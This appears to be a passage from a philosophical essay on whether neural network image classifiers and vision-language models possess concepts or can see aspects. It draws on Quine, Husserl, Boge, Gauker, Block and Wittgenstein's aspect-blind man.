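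An earlier version of the article, Räz (2022), *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, concludes that our ability to identify concepts in networks is "severely limited". Another difficulty is that researchers may now use a language model to list the relevant concepts and a vision-language model to label the pictures that show them, as *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes. A match between a unit and "ear" then shows that the unit responds to pictures that another network labels "ear".

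Räz's doubts go back to a thought experiment of Quine's. A linguist hears the speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and can't tell whether the word means "rabbit" or "rabbit parts that belong together". Räz compares the linguist to a researcher trying to work out what a network's activity stands for, while Demichelis (2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares the linguist to the machine. During training, a classifier receives only our pictures and labels, and many different categories would fit them all.

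Despite these doubts, Räz thinks there is evidence that networks learn more than lists of examples. A network that has to recognise both cats and dogs seems to develop features, such as fur and paws, that it uses for both. If so, it has learned something about how the categories are related, and Räz counts such relations as part of a concept's meaning.

### Can similarity fix what belongs to a category?

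Edmund Husserl attacked Locke's theory of abstraction in *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), and his objection also applies to convolutional networks if Buckner is right that they abstract in something like Locke's way. A red triangle resembles a red square in colour and a green triangle in shape. To form the category "red", a system has to group the triangle with the square, so something must determine that colour is what matters. If the system has only similarity to go by, it can pick out likeness in colour only because this likeness resembles other likenesses it has met. But those likenesses also resemble one another in some respects and not in others, so the same question arises again, without end.

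Husserl concluded that to call two things alike, we must already have in mind the one respect in which they are alike. Jerry Fodor likewise argued that similarity of meaning presupposes sameness of meaning, so we can't use similarity to explain sameness.

A network, however, doesn't need to have a respect in mind, because its weights can settle the matter. Suppose it measures the difference between two figures as

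$$d = w_c\,\Delta_{\text{colour}} + w_s\,\Delta_{\text{shape}}$$

where each Δ is 0 if the figures match in that respect and 1 if they don't. With a weight of 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for shape, the red triangle is 0.1 away from the red square and 0.9 away from the green triangle. If the weights are the other way round, so is the grouping. Training with the label "red" moves the weights in one direction and training with "triangle" moves them in the other. The network makes no further comparison, so there is no regress.

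This explains how a network can group things, but Husserl wanted more than grouping. A sliver with angles of 1, 1 and 178 degrees is a triangle, even though it looks much less like one than a figure with three straight sides and a tiny gap at one corner, which isn't. Anyone who has the concept of a triangle can see why only the sliver counts, while a space of similarities gives no reason to draw the line there. People don't draw an exact line around dogs or cups, as their typicality ratings and split judgements show. Husserl's argument is therefore much more convincing for geometry and arithmetic than for most ImageNet categories.

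Similarity also can't distinguish one cat seen twice from two cats that look alike. Someone looking at two photographs can wonder whether they show the same cat, but a classifier labels both "cat" and has no output for whether the cats are the same. Quine thought that people represent objects, rather than just more or less cat-like scenes, only once they can use words such as "same" and "another". Later research suggests that children represent objects before they have mastered such words.

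A possible remedy is to combine two systems. The first learns from similarities, as networks do. When its output is close enough to a category, it triggers a symbol such as CAT in the second system, which handles logic. A vision-language model is a little like this, but its language half is also a network trained on examples. If such a model can reliably tell whether two photographs show the same cat, then either it has somehow acquired the second system or a network can do this without one.

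### Concepts and their stand-ins

Boge sets a lower standard than Husserl. He wants an account of concepts that covers animals as well as people. In an example he takes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third always as a threat. The first dog seems to combine the same few representations in different ways. Animals can also represent things that aren't in front of them, such as a distant place they want to reach.

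Another example is Alex, a parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained to answer questions about objects. Alex could say how two objects were alike or different, such as in colour or shape, even when the objects and colours were new to the test. The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels explain this by crediting him with a "minimal semantic net". On their view, to have a concept of red he needs at least one contrasting colour and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that he can combine with the colours. Boge concludes that concepts are fairly stable but revisable representations that are connected in meaning, and that we have reason to attribute them to a creature when they explain what it can do.

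According to Boge, networks have something less than concepts, which he calls functional concept proxies. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in some set of tasks, but fails to do so in at least one task outside the set. The notion is broad enough that Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person". He thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies nobody built into them. The term suits a fixed classifier well. Its output for "dog" plays the role of our concept when the task is to name photographs, but not when the task is to infer that the animal shown might bite.

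Boge's main evidence is less convincing. An image generator produced pictures of bedrooms that contained beds but also greyish-violet smudges. No person would learn that smudges belong with beds, so Boge doubts that beds, or anything else, meant anything to the network. But a smudge in a picture doesn't show that its maker represents smudges as furniture. A painter who knows what a bed is can still drip paint on the canvas, and Firestone's distinction between competence and performance applies here too.

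The researchers removed the smudges by finding the units that caused them and switching them off. The network did not detect or correct the fault itself. Boge makes a related point about training, which reduces one fixed measure of error, whereas a student who has barely heard of epigenetics can go on connecting the idea with diabetes, antibiotics and other topics. Similarly, a birdwatcher who learns that a supposed sparrow was a dunnock can work out which earlier sightings were probably wrong too, but a classifier's categories change only when someone retrains it.

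People can also give reasons for a label. If you ask a woman why she called an animal a cat, she may mention its whiskers. *Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts*, a 2025 chapter on Wittgenstein and AI, argues that no such answer is true of a convolutional network. When a program follows written rules, it can be literally true that it decided as it did because the case met criteria A, B and C, and a person could go through the same steps. For a convolutional network, we can describe the weights and how training set them, but this gives us no line of reasoning to follow.

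The chapter nevertheless recommends that Wittgensteinians be "intensely relaxed" about such systems. At least one good reason for this is that people usually recognise a friend's face without applying any criteria, and may come up with reasons only afterwards, if asked. So labelling an image without reasoning doesn't by itself make a classifier unlike a person. Unlike a classifier, though, a person can then discuss the reasons for the label and withdraw it if they turn out to be bad.

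### Models that can explain themselves

Boge expected that the case for saying that systems with several kinds of input have concepts might eventually improve, and it has with the vision-language models of 2026. They can identify which features make an animal look like a cat, infer that it might chase mice, and withdraw the label "animal" when told that it is a toy. A fixed classifier lacks these abilities. Researchers could easily put Pepperberg's questions to vision-language models, using newly made objects.

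A model that revises its label when corrected could just be agreeing with the user, so a tester should also tell it, falsely, that a picture of a cat shows a lorry. Someone who has the concept of a cat would disagree, or at least ask for an explanation. Corrections also tend not to last, because telling a model about its mistake doesn't change its weights. It may repeat the mistake in the next conversation unless the system stores the correction or its developers retrain it.

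The reason a model gives may also have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. The benchmark *VIGOR* (2026) tests whether the visual reasons models give are correct, but a reason can be correct about the picture without explaining why the model chose the label. In Takatsuki and colleagues' experiments, for example, the hint that the animal's name began with "r" worked mostly through the language model. If the model then justified "rabbit" by pointing to the ears, it would describe the drawing correctly but misstate why its answer had changed.

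It is also unclear whether a model's concepts are part of how it processes the picture, as Berger and Rosenthal think people's concepts are part of seeing a dog as a dog, or affect only what it says afterwards. The duck-rabbit experiments offer some evidence for the first possibility, since individual patches gave "bird" or "rabbit" before the model had answered. *iLens* (2026) sets a broader test, in which the model receives a picture with a general instruction to describe the scene. The researchers then try to recover words such as "cube", "cat" or "tall" from the positions that correspond to an object, without having asked about that object. Success would show that the model represents the object in a form close to the one it uses for words. To show that the model relies on this representation, researchers would also have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes.

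It is hard to deny that the best of these models have some concepts by Boge's modest standard, but that doesn't settle whether they in any sense see things as instances of those concepts.

### Does human vision need concepts?

Even if a classifier lacks concepts, that may not set it apart from human vision, though the argument above assumes that it does. Block thinks that infants see colours as belonging to categories before they have concepts of colour, and Gauker thinks that even adults can see a thing as a duck without using the concept of a duck. If either is right, the part of a person that does the visual sorting may not use concepts either, and we should compare a classifier with that part rather than with a whole person who reasons about ducks.

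Buckner's account encourages this comparison. He assumes that the human brain unfolds categories below the level of anything a person can notice or describe. When you recognise a chair from behind, you don't work out that it is a chair, and you couldn't say how your visual system allowed for the angle. It would be unfair to expect the network to reason at a stage where people don't.

Gauker's theory fits a classifier surprisingly well. A network's features place each picture at a point in a space of similarities, much like the marks in his theory, so a classifier can place the duck-rabbit nearer to the ducks than to the rabbits. His standard of accuracy depends on how the senses normally work in a species, and a classifier belongs to no species. But he accepts that a thermometer's readings can be wrong, so something need not belong to a species to be inaccurate.

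Block's marks of perception provide clearer evidence against the comparison. A standard classifier doesn't adapt, because it gives the same outputs for a picture whatever it processed before. It shows no rivalry either, since it returns one fixed set of scores for a blend of a face and a house. Block allows that a robot might perceive without ever adapting, so classifiers may still do something like perceptual sorting, though differently from people.

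Philosophers who think that concepts shape all adult perception won't accept the reply. In *Wittgenstein on Aspect-Seeing, the Nature of Discursive Consciousness*, Eldridge grants that many animals are conscious, but holds that only humans can be aware of seeing an object as this or that, under a concept. Even if he is right, being aware of seeing-as requires more than sorting. An infant who sees a ball as red presumably isn't aware of seeing it under a concept, but few people would conclude that the infant's vision isn't human.

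A fixed classifier lacks concepts, so it differs from people who think about what they see. This lack also distinguishes it from human visual sorting only if conceptualists are right that such sorting involves concepts. Networks also use features that people mostly ignore, which is firmer evidence of a difference because it doesn't depend on which theory of concepts is true.

### Is a classifier aspect-blind?

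Wittgenstein's aspect-blind man seems to be a good model for a classifier. He can find the black cross in a figure, but he never sees the double cross switch between a black cross and a white one. A classifier can also learn to pick out such figures, and its answer doesn't change as long as the picture stays the same.

Wittgenstein's question, as Day quotes it in *Wanting to Say Something*, was whether there could be "human beings" unable to see something as something. He takes away one ability and leaves the rest of human life in place. A fixed classifier never had most of the rest:

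| | Aspect-blind man | Fixed classifier | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds figures containing a black cross | yes | only if trained to | can try when asked |
| follows a new instruction, such as "now find a white one" | yes | no | often |
| can learn that a drawing has two readings | yes | no | yes |
| says "Now it's a rabbit!" | not to report a change he sees | no | can produce the words |

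The term "aspect-blind" seems to fit a classifier poorly, because it describes a person who can see but cannot see one thing as another. Such a person still knows the difference between a picture and the thing it shows, and can read a drawing of a cube as a plan. A classifier receives a grid of numbers in every case. It may label both a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a painting of a cat "cat", with nothing in its output to mark the difference.

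The two also fail to switch for different reasons. The man lacks a kind of experience, whereas the classifier repeats the same calculation. An engineer could add random noise and a form of fatigue so that the classifier's label for the duck-rabbit flipped every few seconds. Its behaviour would then be more like a person's, but, as Wittgenstein said of the scanning eyes, we would still need other evidence that an aspect had changed for anyone.

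Some readers think the aspect-blind man would have lost much more. Nachtomy and Blank (2015), in *Wittgenstein on Aspect Blindness and Meaning Blindness*, argue that people need to see aspects to follow rules and so to use language. They cite a remark in which Wittgenstein calls someone "meaning blind" if they can't learn to use the words "to see the sign as an arrow". They suggest that such a person couldn't use an arrow as we do, to find the way or to direct someone else. If so, the aspect-blind man would be closer to a classifier, which can label a road sign "left arrow" without any idea of going left.

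But this is hard to reconcile with what Wittgenstein says the man can do. Someone who can obey "Show me figures containing a black cross" is already following a rule and using language. Nachtomy and Blank admit the texts are far from decisive, and other interpreters think Wittgenstein meant a much narrower loss, such as a lack of feeling for how a piece of music should sound.

Vision-language models fit the comparison with the aspect-blind man no better. They can report a change of aspect in good English, which he never does, but they lack the rest of a human life, which he has.

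### Sorting and experience

Whether a network categorises and whether it experiences anything are different questions. Blindsight suggests that sorting may not require conscious experience, and if Berger and Rosenthal are right about the person who sees red while half asleep, experience may not require sorting either. Boge also separates the two questions. He is cautious about concepts in networks mainly because of missing connections in meaning, but also because evidence for consciousness is lacking.

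Labelling an image and seeing it as something are easy to confuse when the subject is a human face. In *Portraits, Facial Perception, and Aspect-Seeing*, Vrahimis (2022) compares an artist's portrait with an image from a machine that simulates how the brain processes faces. The artist can see the sitter both as an arrangement of shapes and colours and as a face with an expression, and uses this ability to make the portrait. Vrahimis denies that the machine can see both aspects.

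A network may have information about both the colours in a portrait and the sitter's expression, but that isn't the same as seeing the face in the patches of paint. Its early layers respond to colours and edges, and later ones may distinguish a smile from a frown. A vision-language model can also describe the same portrait as patches of ochre and grey or as a tired old man, depending on the question. Similarly, a person can know that a drawing is a duck-rabbit without seeing it change. An artist who darkens the corner of a mouth until the sitter looks amused is watching for the expression to appear.

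According to Vrahimis, the difference is harder to make out for someone who has only the finished picture. He therefore separates how accurately a portrait represents the sitter from how well it conveys the artist's reflection on meeting the sitter face to face. He argues that artificial intelligence can mimic this reflection but can't exactly reproduce it. His conclusion depends on the machine never having experienced meeting anyone, so it would hold even for a machine that sorted faces and expressions exactly as people do.
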